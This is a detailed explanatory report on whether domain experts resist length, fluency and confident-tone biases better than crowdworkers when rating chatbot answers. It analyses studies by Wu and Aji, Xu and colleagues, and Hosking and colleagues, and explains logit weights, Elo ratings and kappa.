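# Whether domain experts resist length and polish better than crowdworkers when judging chatbot answers

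## What is being compared, and how a bias toward length is measured

Companies that build chatbots depend on people to judge the answers, because most of what users ask has no answer key. A rater reads the question and either scores an answer or says which of two answers is better (a pairwise preference). Developers add up these preferences to rank models, and they also train on them, so that the chatbot learns to produce the kind of answer raters choose. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared a family of open models before and after training on preference pairs, and found that the largest model's average answer grew from 184 to 267 words.

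Raters tend to favour longer and better-presented answers. A common remedy is to replace crowdworkers with domain experts. Whether that works depends partly on what counts as a bias and partly on how one compares the two groups, since they differ in more than knowledge.

### Who rates, and how

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) used a fairly typical procedure to compare 30 models in ten Indian languages, with workers from Karya, an Indian data company, as judges. In a smartphone app, each worker read a question and two answers without the models' names, chose one answer or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three workers judged every pair, and the majority decided the result. Half of the questions concerned health or finance, where a fluent answer can be wrong in ways that an ordinary reader will miss.

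On voting sites, or arenas, visitors instead bring their own questions. On Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs, a visitor types a question, sees two anonymous answers, may continue the conversation, and then votes.

In this report, a domain expert is a rater with training or professional experience in the subject of the answer, though studies differ in how much they require. Everyone else, including patients, is a lay rater. A crowdworker is a lay rater who takes individual paid tasks through an online platform. As an example of expert raters, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, recruited 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience to judge answers to legal tasks.

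The argument for paying domain experts is that a rater who cannot check an answer has to rely on surface cues, which are features a rater can see without knowing the subject, such as length, formatting, fluency, tone or the number of citations. Adding more lay raters does not obviously help. Yang and colleagues point out that raters can agree closely because they have all converged on the same surface cues.

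### When a preference for length is a bias

Length bias is a preference for a longer answer beyond what its extra correct and relevant content justifies. Suppose a patient asks about the dose of a drug. A judge has good reason to prefer the longer of two answers if it adds a warning about alcohol, but not if it adds only a paragraph on the drug's history. Length bias is hard to measure because longer answers are usually also more complete, meaning they cover more of what the question needs.

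Hu and colleagues proposed splitting a judge's preference into two parts. Desirability covers matters such as correctness and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. Their first tests used a late-2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. An answer pasted three times over, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than it won. Answers produced when the researchers asked for detail beat ordinary ones.

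The researchers also asked human raters to compare answers. The raters preferred the detailed answers to the standard reference answers 61.6% of the time, and deliberately concise answers only 10.8% of the time. When the researchers matched the reference answers to these answers in length, the figures were 56.0% and 29.6%. A good part of the preference against concise answers was therefore associated with length, although a reference answer written to a word limit may also be worse. Separating out the part associated with length doesn't settle which preferences are justified, since an answer can contain a lot of information that nobody needed.

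Polish raises the same problem. It means fluent wording, tidy formatting and a confident or warm tone, considered apart from content. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA. After controlling for the model that wrote each answer and the other features they measured, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, and one with a standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds. The bold-text figure fell from 20.4% when they added length and language to the analysis, because longer answers tend to have more formatting. They caution that these results don't show a bias, since better models may write fuller and better-organised answers. Only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could show whether there is one.

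### Three hypotheses about experts

If experts do judge differently, there are at least three ways it could happen, and they have different consequences for anyone paying the bill.

The most optimistic hypothesis is immunity, in which experts ignore surface cues because they can see the substance directly. A more modest one is outweighing. Length and polish sway experts as much as anyone, but correctness counts for more with them, so an error makes them reject a long answer that a lay rater would have chosen. A third is substitution, in which experts ignore the cues that sway lay raters but rely on different ones, perhaps citations, technical vocabulary or a professional tone. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes something similar in AI judges, a "concreteness bias" toward answers with authoritative citations, numbers and complex terms, but this doesn't show whether physicians or lawyers share it.

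It is also possible, of course, that expertise makes no difference.

### Why the weight on length misleads by itself

A small model makes the hypotheses easier to tell apart. Let a rater choose between answers A and B, and write

logit P(choose A) = b × (length difference) + c × (quality difference)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). Both differences are A minus B in some fixed unit, b is the weight the rater gives to length, and c is the weight given to quality. When the right-hand side is zero, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. Under immunity, b should be near zero for experts. Under outweighing, experts should have the same b as lay raters but a larger c. Under substitution, the equation needs another term, for citations or jargon, and experts should give that term more weight than lay raters do.

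Comparing only the two groups' b can be misleading. The invented example below uses an answer that is one unit longer and one unit worse than its rival.

| Invented group | b | c | b/c | Chance of choosing the longer, worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Experts | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 31% |
| Careless crowdworkers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 50% |

For the crowdworkers the sum is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which gives 50%. For the experts it is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, and 1/(1 + e^0.8) is about 31%. The experts are much less likely to choose the bad long answer, even though their b is larger. Judged by b alone, the experts would look more biased than the crowdworkers, and the careless crowdworkers would look the least biased.

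The careless row shows why. Every rater makes some choices at random, through haste, boredom or error. Suppose the true weights are β for length and γ for quality, and μ is how consistently the rater applies them. From the choices, we can estimate only the products b = μβ and c = μγ, not μ itself. Bierlaire makes this point about choice models in general in a teaching note, *Note on the scale parameter*. A less consistent rater has a smaller μ, which shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. Dividing b by c cancels μ and leaves β/γ, the amount of quality the rater will give up for one more unit of length. Economists who study consumer choice divide by the weight on price for the same reason.

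The ratio also has weaknesses. It becomes unstable when c is close to zero. It also depends on who measured quality. If the measure is another expert's opinion, expert raters will show a high c partly because they share a profession's habits. Finally, carelessness can lower c without changing b, because a hurried rater still sees which answer is longer but may miss an error in the fourth paragraph.

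Both weights matter when interpreting experiments. If two answers are equally good and one is longer by a unit, the hypothetical experts choose the longer one 60% of the time and the crowdworkers 57%. A test that only pads answers measures how much length sways judges, and it can make experts look worse than they would if the longer answer had something wrong with it.

### Pulling length and quality apart

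To estimate b and c, a researcher needs pairs in which length and quality are not correlated, but in ordinary data they often are. Yang and colleagues had a model write legal answers at three levels of quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Always choosing the longer answer (the length rule) would therefore have scored almost perfectly. The lawyers picked the better answer 66.9% of the time.

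The results by seniority show how little we can learn about bias from such data. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the better answer, which was nearly always the longer one, 74% of the time, while those with twenty years or more did so 56% of the time. Any of three things could explain the drop: senior lawyers may care less for length, they may put less value on the kind of quality the researchers had built in, or they may have clicked through faster.

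So the researchers reversed the lengths by keeping each top-level answer and regenerating its weaker rival to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments. They had preferred the top-level answer in 70.3% of these pairs before the reversal, and they preferred it in 43.7% afterwards. If length helped the better answer before exactly as much as it hurt it afterwards, and nothing else changed, the whole fall of 26.7 percentage points comes from length. Half of that fall, 13.3 points, is then the part of the original 20.3-point lead over chance that came from length. That is about two thirds of the lawyers' apparent preference for quality, and the remaining 7.0 points came from everything else.

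That makes it unlikely that lawyers are immune to length, but doesn't rule it out. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the longer regenerated answers may also have contained more useful analysis. Their study also had no lay raters, so it cannot show whether lawyers resist length better than other people would.

Another approach is to add filler to an answer or cut a complete answer short. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges, does both. It predicts that a judge who follows length alone will prefer the padded answer to the original and the complete answer to the truncated one. A judge who follows quality will also prefer the complete answer to the truncated one, but will rate the padded answer as equal to the original or worse. Padding does not fully isolate the effect of length either, because rewriting an answer can also change its fluency and style, a concern that *A Survey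 on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises.

A single b simplifies how length affects votes. In the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. The lawyers did not clearly favour the longer answer more as the gap in words grew, so they may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

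### What else differs between experts and crowdworkers

Knowledge is rarely the only thing that changes when a developer replaces one group with the other.

- Time per item. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, although they had leave to spend up to 20. A group that reads for longer will catch more errors whatever its training.
- Pay. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour depending on where they had recruited them, and many of the lawyers worked for free. Money and professional pride both affect how carefully people read.
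- Instructions. The same lawyers also scored answers against detailed checklists. By those scores the better answer came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, against 66.9% when they simply chose between two. That gap arose within one pool of experts, so a study that gives experts a checklist and crowdworkers a free choice cannot credit the difference to expertise.
- The questions asked. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their field, and arena visitors ask about whatever interests them. People judge answers better when they chose the topic.

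The number of judgments behind each verdict also matters. If single raters are right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time, so three crowdworkers together can match one expert who is more accurate than any of them. Some comparisons at least use the same answers for both groups, including the planted-error experiment with crowdworkers and graduates and the preference data in which both kinds of rater judged the same pairs.

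### Kappa and Elo

Two statistics turn up throughout this literature. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters each choose A half of the time, chance alone gives 50% agreement, so an observed 75% yields a kappa of 0.5. The Karya workers reached 0.54 on pairs. A high kappa doesn't show that raters are right. If the longer answer appears equally often as A and as B, raters who all choose the longer answer without reading either one would have a kappa of 1.

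An Elo rating, which comes from chess, turns many pairwise results into one score per model. The expected score of model A against model B is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

where R(A) and R(B) are the two ratings. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap of 100 points means that the higher model should win 64% of the votes, the figure that *RSI Arena* (2026) gives for its own ratings. A larger gap means a more reliable preference, so careless voting squeezes the ratings together just as it shrinks b and c. The two scales convert directly, because the expected score is the same logistic curve: one unit of a coefficient equals about 174 Elo points. The extra unit of length in the invented example is worth 52 points with the crowdworkers and 69 with the experts, while a unit of quality is worth 52 and 208.

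## Answers with planted errors, judged by crowdworkers and graduates

For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 for correct answers and deliberately faulty ones, long and short. They showed these to crowdworkers and to a smaller group of people with master's degrees. Because they had planted the errors, they knew which answers were wrong without another rater's opinion, and could compare how well the two groups resisted length.

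### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji took their questions from a set of 80 published by the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. They dropped the questions on mathematics, coding and numerical estimation because checking the answers takes expertise, and the creative questions because judging the answers is a matter of taste. That left 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress.

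GPT-4 answered each question in about 100 words and again in about 50. At each length it wrote six versions:

- a correct answer
- an answer with one minor factual error
- an answer with about three minor factual errors
- an answer with about three major factual errors
- an answer with the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English
- an answer with the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner

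Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major ones were false claims and bad advice. Among the answers about stress, the one with minor errors recommended meditation with a professional called John Zen, and the one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The researchers read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the requested errors.

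Twelve types of answer make 66 pairs. Showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions gave 5,280 comparisons. The crowdworkers were 377 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They each judged 14 pairs on average, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie, and could not submit a verdict until 20 seconds had passed.

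The second group had 20 people, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They followed the same instructions but cost more, so they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, ten each. "Graduates" describes them better than "experts", Wu and Aji's term, because the researchers did not select them for knowledge of any subject and had chosen questions that didn't require it.

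### What brevity costs and what errors cost

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, treating each type of answer as a player. Every type started at 1000, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers, long | Crowdworkers, short | Graduates, long | Graduates, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
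| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowdworkers rated a long answer full of major errors above a short correct one, at 1025 against 970. Graduates rated the short correct answer higher, at 1029 against 892. With ties counted as half a win, the crowdworkers' 55-point gap means an expected score of about 58% for the long answer, and the graduates' 137-point gap means about 69% for the short one.

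The reversal occurred because graduates penalized errors more heavily than crowdworkers did, while both groups favored length by nearly the same margin. Among correct answers, the long version led the short one by 121 points with crowdworkers and 133 with graduates. Three major errors lowered a long answer's score by 66 points with crowdworkers and 270 with graduates. Dividing the length gap by the error gap, as with b and c earlier, gives 1.8 for crowdworkers and 0.5 for graduates.

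These figures come from only a few cells of the table, but the other cells show the same pattern. Averaged over all six versions, long answers scored 93 points higher than short ones with crowdworkers and 154 points higher with graduates. Averaged over both lengths, major errors lowered scores by 50 points with crowdworkers and 234 with graduates. The ratio of the length gap to the error gap is therefore 1.9 for crowdworkers and 0.7 for graduates. Graduates still appear much less willing to trade accuracy for length, even though their average length gap was larger.

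So the graduates seem to give correctness more weight than length, though length still influences them. They rated a long answer with about three minor errors (1024) almost the same as a short correct one (1029), and a long answer with one minor error well above the short one (1137). Apparently, an invented name or a wrong number bothered them less than the absence of half the answer.

Some of that preference for length may have been justified, because a correct answer of 50 words usually has room for fewer suggestions than one of 100. Wu and Aji also note that they had asked judges to consider the level of detail, among other criteria. The two groups can still be compared without separating a reasonable wish for completeness from a bias toward length, because both judged the same kinds of answer under the same instructions.

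### Spelling and grammar

The answers with language mistakes test the effect of polish because their facts are right but their wording is poor. Among long answers, crowdworkers rated the ungrammatical version (1015) slightly below the one with major factual errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day (1025). Graduates rated them 1108 and 892, which gives the ungrammatical but accurate answer an expected score of 78% against the fluent but wrong one.

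It is harder to say whether graduates cared less about polish in itself. In long answers, grammatical mistakes lowered scores by 54 points with graduates and 76 with crowdworkers, but in short answers they lowered scores by 174 points with graduates and 49 with crowdworkers. Graduates clearly put more weight on facts relative to language than crowdworkers did.

Wu and Aji summarise their results by saying that raters favoured answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones. This summary therefore fits the crowdworkers much better than the graduates, for whom it is true only of long answers with one minor error.

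### Separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language

An overall verdict doesn't show what the rater based it on, so Wu and Aji ran another round in which raters judged each pair separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language.

On helpfulness, graduates rewarded length far more than crowdworkers did. Graduates rated the long correct answer at 1208 and the short one at 979, a gap of 229 points, which gives the long answer an expected score of 79% against the short one. Crowdworkers rated them at 1045 and 983, a gap of 62 points and an expected score of 59%. The definition of helpfulness that raters saw included taking the answer's depth into account, so the graduates may just have followed it more consistently.

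The accuracy ratings are harder to justify. The long and short correct answers both contained no errors, and raters could declare two answers equally accurate. Yet graduates rated the long answer 1180 for accuracy and the short one 1040, while crowdworkers rated them 1056 and 963. These gaps give the long answer an expected score of 69% among graduates and 63% among crowdworkers. A generous reading is that raters gave credit for the number of true statements. Otherwise, this is the clearest length bias in the experiment, because accuracy was defined only as factual correctness and logical consistency. Graduates favored the long answer at least as much as crowdworkers did.

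Asking crowdworkers directly about accuracy did little to help them catch errors. They gave short answers with major errors an accuracy rating of 955, against 963 for short answers with none. So they didn't overlook errors in the overall comparison only because they thought other qualities mattered more.

### Which group favours length less

Wu and Aji also report that every kind of judge tended to choose the longer answer, GPT-4 the most and the graduates the least. The Elo ratings seem to contradict the finding about graduates. Averaged over all 36 pairings of a long answer type with a short one, the ratings imply an expected score for the longer answer of 63% with crowdworkers and 69% with graduates.

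The graduates called more ties, which can reconcile the two results. Suppose, with invented tie rates, that crowdworkers choose the longer answer in 58% of comparisons, the shorter in 32%, and a tie in 10%, while graduates choose the longer in 54%, the shorter in 16%, and a tie in 30%. Counting ties as halves, as Elo ratings do, the longer answer scores 63% with crowdworkers and 69% with graduates. The graduates would look less biased by how often they chose the longer answer, but more biased by Elo ratings, because they favoured it more heavily when they didn't call a tie.

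Careless voting by crowdworkers would also have narrowed the gaps between their ratings, which could explain why graduates seemed to reward length so much more on helpfulness. The 2023 version of GPT-4, acting as a judge, seldom called a tie and spread its ratings much further apart. It put 386 points between long and short correct answers, and 621 between correct long answers and those with major errors. Its length gap was about three times that of either human group, but the ratio of its length gap to its error gap, 0.6, was close to the graduates'.

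The sample is also small. Only about 109 of the graduates' 200 comparisons would have paired a long type of answer with a short one, and chance can shift a percentage based on that many verdicts by about five points. The difference between 63% and 69% is hardly larger than that. The experiment gives no good grounds for saying which group cared more about length in itself.

### How far 200 comparisons go

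The difference over factual errors is better supported, though it too rests on limited data. Each type of answer appeared in about 33 of the graduates' comparisons and 880 of the crowdworkers'. Graduates compared any given pair of types directly about three times, and crowdworkers about 80 times. The 69% for the short correct answer is therefore inferred from how the two types fared against all the others, rather than counted from direct comparisons.

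By a rough calculation, chance shifts a graduate rating by about 50 points and the difference between two such ratings by about 70. Major errors lowered the rating by 270 points, nearly four times the 70 expected from chance, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The short correct answer's 137-point lead is about twice the 70, so it is probably real but not certain. The five-point gap between the short correct answer and the long one with three minor errors shows only that their ratings were close. Each graduate gave ten of the verdicts, so one or two people with unusual habits could have shifted the results more than this calculation allows.

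Wu and Aji defend the sample size by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player. That rule of thumb is meant for placing one player on a wide scale, and it is less reassuring when the task is to separate twelve types of answer with similar ratings. The rating method also adds a small distortion. Each verdict could move a rating by at most 32 points, so a rating that starts at 1000 covers only about four-fifths of the distance to its proper value in 33 comparisons. The true gaps in the graduates' ratings were therefore probably somewhat wider than the table shows, but this should affect length and errors about equally and leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

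Crowdworkers and graduates agreed on individual pairs at a rate barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08 on the 200 comparisons that both groups judged. Only one graduate judged each pair, so we can't tell whether graduates would have agreed more with each other. The graduates also tended to prefer whichever answer came second. The full set of crowdworker comparisons cancels out this bias because it shows every pair in both orders, but a sample of 200 may not.

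### Knowledge or time

The graduates' greater attention to facts, if real, may not be due to their education. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the crowdworkers had to spend at least 20 seconds and many may have submitted soon afterwards. People in a hurry can miss errors but still see which answer is longer, so haste would produce the pattern in the table, with both groups giving length the same weight and the crowdworkers giving errors much less.

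The planted errors make this explanation more plausible. Raters don't need a master's degree to doubt that ten cups of coffee a day helps with stress. For errors this obvious, a company might get most of the benefit by paying ordinary raters to read more slowly, but the experiment had no such group to compare. Careful reading alone won't reveal a wrong drug dose in an otherwise sensible answer. Wu and Aji excluded questions of that kind, which are the ones people usually propose hiring domain experts to judge.

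### Confident tone and wrong answers

An assertive tone, like length and grammar, can hide an error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five language models to write either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way. They hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, who marked which kinds of error each answer contained, using a list based partly on the reasons experts had given for their scores in an earlier study. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and treated their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth.

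Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. They marked cautious answers as wrong more often than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so had less room for false claims.

In a second test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although there was no particular reason to expect more false statements in it than in the answer beside it. Their impression of one quality affected their judgment of another, much as length raised the accuracy ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment.

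Their experiment is good evidence that a confident tone misleads crowdworkers. It is weaker evidence about experts, because the only "experts" were the researchers, who had designed the test and whose verdicts served as the standard. If that tone had led them to miss errors too, the results would not have shown it.

Later studies of medical advice had mixed results for lay raters. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 non-experts to evaluate answers from doctors and from a language model. The participants considered the model's answers as valid as the doctors', despite low accuracy. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found more scepticism among 115 members of the public who read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the case, 42% to 77% of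 participants disagreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate, and 11% to 36% accepted it. Participants' confidence in understanding health information was not significantly related to how far they trusted the advice.

Denecke and Gabarron also found that tone made little difference, which seems to conflict with the earlier result on assertive answers. But their participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, so the tones may have differed too little to test their effect. The researchers also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician's check, and did not vary accuracy and tone independently. Neither study had physicians and the public rate the answers under the same conditions.

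*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an undated article from Columbia DBMI, describes an experiment in which both laypeople and physicians made diagnoses with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. A fluent explanation improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the advice was right and reduced it by about 21% when the advice was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

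This is a better test of domain knowledge than the one with graduates, because the physicians had training in the subject and the errors concerned diagnoses. But it measures the physicians' own diagnoses, which they could make from their own knowledge while ignoring the explanation. Rating chatbot answers requires judging the explanation itself, and a physician who isn't misled by a fluent answer may still score it higher than a clumsy one.

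## Specialists in seven fields judging long-form answers

Wu and Aji chose questions that anyone could judge. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) instead hired people trained in seven fields to judge answers of one or more paragraphs to open questions in their own subjects. They conclude that experts judge answers by properties such as completeness and factuality, while crowdworkers tend to fixate on surface properties.

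One of their own results fits this conclusion badly. The length rule, which always picks the longer answer, predicted 68% of the experts' choices and a smaller share of choices in every set of crowdworker judgments they tested.

### Thirteen freelancers and 140 pairs of answers

Xu and colleagues recruited on Upwork, a site for freelance work. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial, and 13 met the requirements and were willing to continue. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some work experience in it, such as teaching or summarising scientific articles. This is a much lower bar than the legal practice Yang and colleagues required of their lawyers. The experts earned $3.25 per question and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, which works out to $6.50 to $13 an hour. By their own account, they still read far more slowly than Wu and Aji's graduates, who took about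 two minutes.

The questions came from two Reddit forums, one where people ask for simple explanations and one where they ask historians questions. Xu and colleagues used posts from the second half of 2021 because the training data of the model they were testing ended that June. The model was text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3, so the results are evidence about raters but not about what current models can do.

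In 75 of the 140 pairs, the experts compared the model's answer with a highly upvoted human answer. In the other 65, they compared two human answers, one with many upvotes and one with fewer. They had to choose one answer from each pair and justify the choice in a paragraph. Each field had one to three experts, and together they made 260 judgments.

### Preferences and agreement by field

| Field | Experts | Chose the model's answer over the human one | Kappa | Median words, model | Median words, human |
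|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 0.52 | 74 | 56 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 0.50 | 70.5 | 55.5 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | – | 60.5 | 101 |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 0.40 | 104.5 | 66 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | – | 111.5 | 72.5 |
| Technology and computing | 1 | 60% | – | 91 | 105 |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 0.65 | 72 | 68 |

The average of the seven percentages is 61.8%, which Xu and colleagues describe as a slight preference for the model. Counting every judgment equally lowers the figure to about 54%, because it gives more weight to the three historians, who made 45 of the 145 judgments on these pairs. Some of the more striking percentages also come from very few judgments, such as the 90% in law, which is nine out of ten choices by one person.

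The model did best in economics and law, where its answers were typically much longer than the human ones. It did worst in history. The median lengths for history look similar, but the human column includes answers from the human-only pairs, and a few human answers were very long. Xu and colleagues report that the human history answers that competed with the model's averaged 356 words. That figure is inconsistent with their table of lengths, which gives an average of 158 words for all human history answers. By either figure, the human answers were far longer on average than the model's, which averaged 85 words.

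So the model tended to do better in fields where it wrote more. Seven fields are too few to support a firm conclusion, and biology doesn't fit the pattern especially well. Xu and colleagues explain the history result differently, saying that history had the longest and most complex questions and answers.

Agreement between experts ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. If each answer wins about half the time, two experts chose the same answer in roughly 70% of pairs in economics and 83% in history. Experts agreed more when both answers were human than when one came from the model.

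Many of the disagreements were about priorities. One question asked how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One physicist rejected this answer because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The other preferred it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp. Both had the training to see the flaw, so more expertise might not have settled the disagreement. Physicians also disagree about answers in their own field.

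### What the two groups wrote about their choices

Xu and colleagues compared the experts' written justifications with those of crowdworkers from an earlier project, *WebGPT*, to find out what the experts based their choices on. In that project, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with quoted references. Paid contractors compared the model's answers with each other and with answers that people had written using the same browser, and could add a comment explaining each choice.

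Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 50 justifications from each group, all for choices between a model's answer and a human one. They noted which of nine properties each justification mentioned and which of these decided the choice.

- Factuality came up in 36 of the experts' justifications and 20 of the crowdworkers'.
- Completeness was decisive for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers 6 times.
- Ease of understanding was decisive equally often in both groups, and more often than any other property.
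- Conciseness and specificity decided the crowdworkers' choices far more often than the experts'.

The difference in factuality is too large to be due to chance, at least if we treat the justifications as independent, but the difference of 12 against 6 could easily be chance with only 50 justifications in each group. The 50 expert justifications came from at most 13 people, so one person's habits could affect several of them.

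The two groups also wrote under different conditions. The experts' form had explicit questions about whether each answer contained factual errors, covered all aspects of the question, was easy to follow and contained irrelevant material. The experts also had instructions to quote any error, explain it and link to a source if they could. Anyone filling in that form would have mentioned factuality more often. The experts wrote about 175 words on average and the crowdworkers 46, which left the crowdworkers less room to mention several properties. Counting only the decisive properties reduces this problem, but the form may also have influenced what the experts treated as decisive.

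The crowdworkers had less reason to look for errors on their own. Nakano and colleagues considered independent research difficult and subjective, so they supplied references that raters could use to judge accuracy instead. One crowdworker marked an answer down because it called a type of chemical bond the weakest when its sources said only that it was weaker than another type. Noticing this took careful reading of the sources but no knowledge of chemistry. An expert in the other group objected that blood thinners do not break down clots, which a rater who saw only the answer would need to know already.

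The experts were at least as ready as the crowdworkers to let ease of understanding decide their judgments, which weighs against the idea that experts are immune to presentation. This isn't necessarily a bias, since an answer for a layperson should be clear. But a fluent answer will often seem clear whether or not it is right.

Conciseness and specificity are both surface cues, but conciseness favors shorter answers and specificity favors longer ones. One crowdworker rejected an answer as "overly detailed" and praised the other for being concise. Another, comparing explanations of why the solar system is flat, found the shorter one "overly brief" and chose the longer for its detail. A group of raters like these could pay close attention to length and still show almost no overall preference for longer answers.

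### How well length predicts the choices

Xu and colleagues tested the length rule as one of several simple baselines for automatic scoring. They used their own data, the WebGPT comparisons, and two sets of non-expert judgments from Krishna, Roy and Iyyer's *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021).

| Judgments | Raters | Pairs | Average words, human and model | Choices the length rule predicted |
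|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, all pairs | Experts | 129 | 108 and 93 | 68% |
| WebGPT, human against model | Crowdworkers | 637 | 112 and 137 | 52% |
| WebGPT, model against model | Crowdworkers | 1,923 | 137 (model only) | 57% |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | Non-experts | 419 | 300 and 182 | 61% |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | Non-experts | 370 | 182 (model only) | 48% |

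One expert's choice predicted another's about 80% of the time, 30 points above the 50% expected from random guessing. The length rule predicted experts' choices 18 points better than guessing. Two WebGPT crowdworkers agreed 73% of the time, 23 points above guessing. For their choices, the length rule beat guessing by 7 points when models wrote both answers and by 2 points when a human wrote one of them.

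With only 129 pairs, the experts' true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The 61% in the third set of non-expert judgments is therefore not clearly different from the experts' figure. The other three figures are low enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Taken at face value, this result is the opposite of what the immunity hypothesis predicts, and it also seems to conflict with the claim that crowdworkers are the ones who fixate on surface properties. Xu and colleagues note that length correlates with human preference and call the correlation spurious, but they treat it as a problem for automatic scoring and do not discuss why it was strongest among the experts.

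Part of the answer may be that the experts' choices were easier to predict, whatever the measure. The paper also tests measures that estimate how likely the question is given the answer, or how closely the answer resembles a reference. Almost all of them did better on the expert pairs than on the WebGPT pairs that compared two models' answers. A GPT-3 model trained on the crowdworkers' preferences predicted 69% of the experts' choices but only 55% and 59% of the crowdworkers'. If the answers in each expert pair differed more in quality, or the experts chose more consistently, any measure that tracks quality even slightly would score higher on those pairs.

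The way the researchers built the expert set probably helped too. They had 140 pairs but tested the length rule on only 129, and they don't explain why. Judging by the kappas, the experts in physics and economics, the two fields with exactly two experts, disagreed on about 11 pairs. If the researchers left those pairs out, the set lost some of its hardest cases. In biology and history, the majority of three experts presumably decided each verdict. In the other sets, each verdict came from one person, so individual mistakes remained.

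But random mistakes alone don't explain the gap. If all WebGPT pairs were equally hard and crowdworkers erred independently, 73% agreement would mean that each crowdworker gave the group's usual verdict about 84% of the time. Without their errors, the length rule's score would rise from 57% to about 60% for comparisons between models, and from 52% to 53% for comparisons between humans and models. Both are still well short of 68%.

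A more important difference may be who wrote the longer answers. In the WebGPT pairs of a human and a model answer, the human answers were shorter on average, and crowdworkers preferred them 61% of the time. The better writers often wrote less, so even a rater who strongly preferred long answers would have had reasons to choose the shorter one. When the crowdworkers judged coherence separately, they favoured the shorter answer in 62% of pairs. When they judged factuality, they favoured the longer answer in 57%, although only 149 pairs had a clear verdict. In the human and model pairs from Krishna and colleagues, the human answers were longer, and raters chose them 81% of the time. The length rule could have scored its 61% there even if the raters did not care about length.

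### More complete answers, or answers that look more complete

Completeness could reconcile the experts' justifications with their apparent preference for length. Longer answers are usually more complete, so experts who checked what each answer covered would choose the longer one fairly often, even if they didn't care about length itself. In the model from the start of the report, an analysis that leaves out completeness would count its effect as part of b, the weight on length.

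The experts may also have used length as a sign of completeness. Omissions are hard to spot because the rater has to recall what should be there, and a longer answer seems to cover more. An expert who relied on that impression would still write that the chosen answer was more complete, and would probably believe it.

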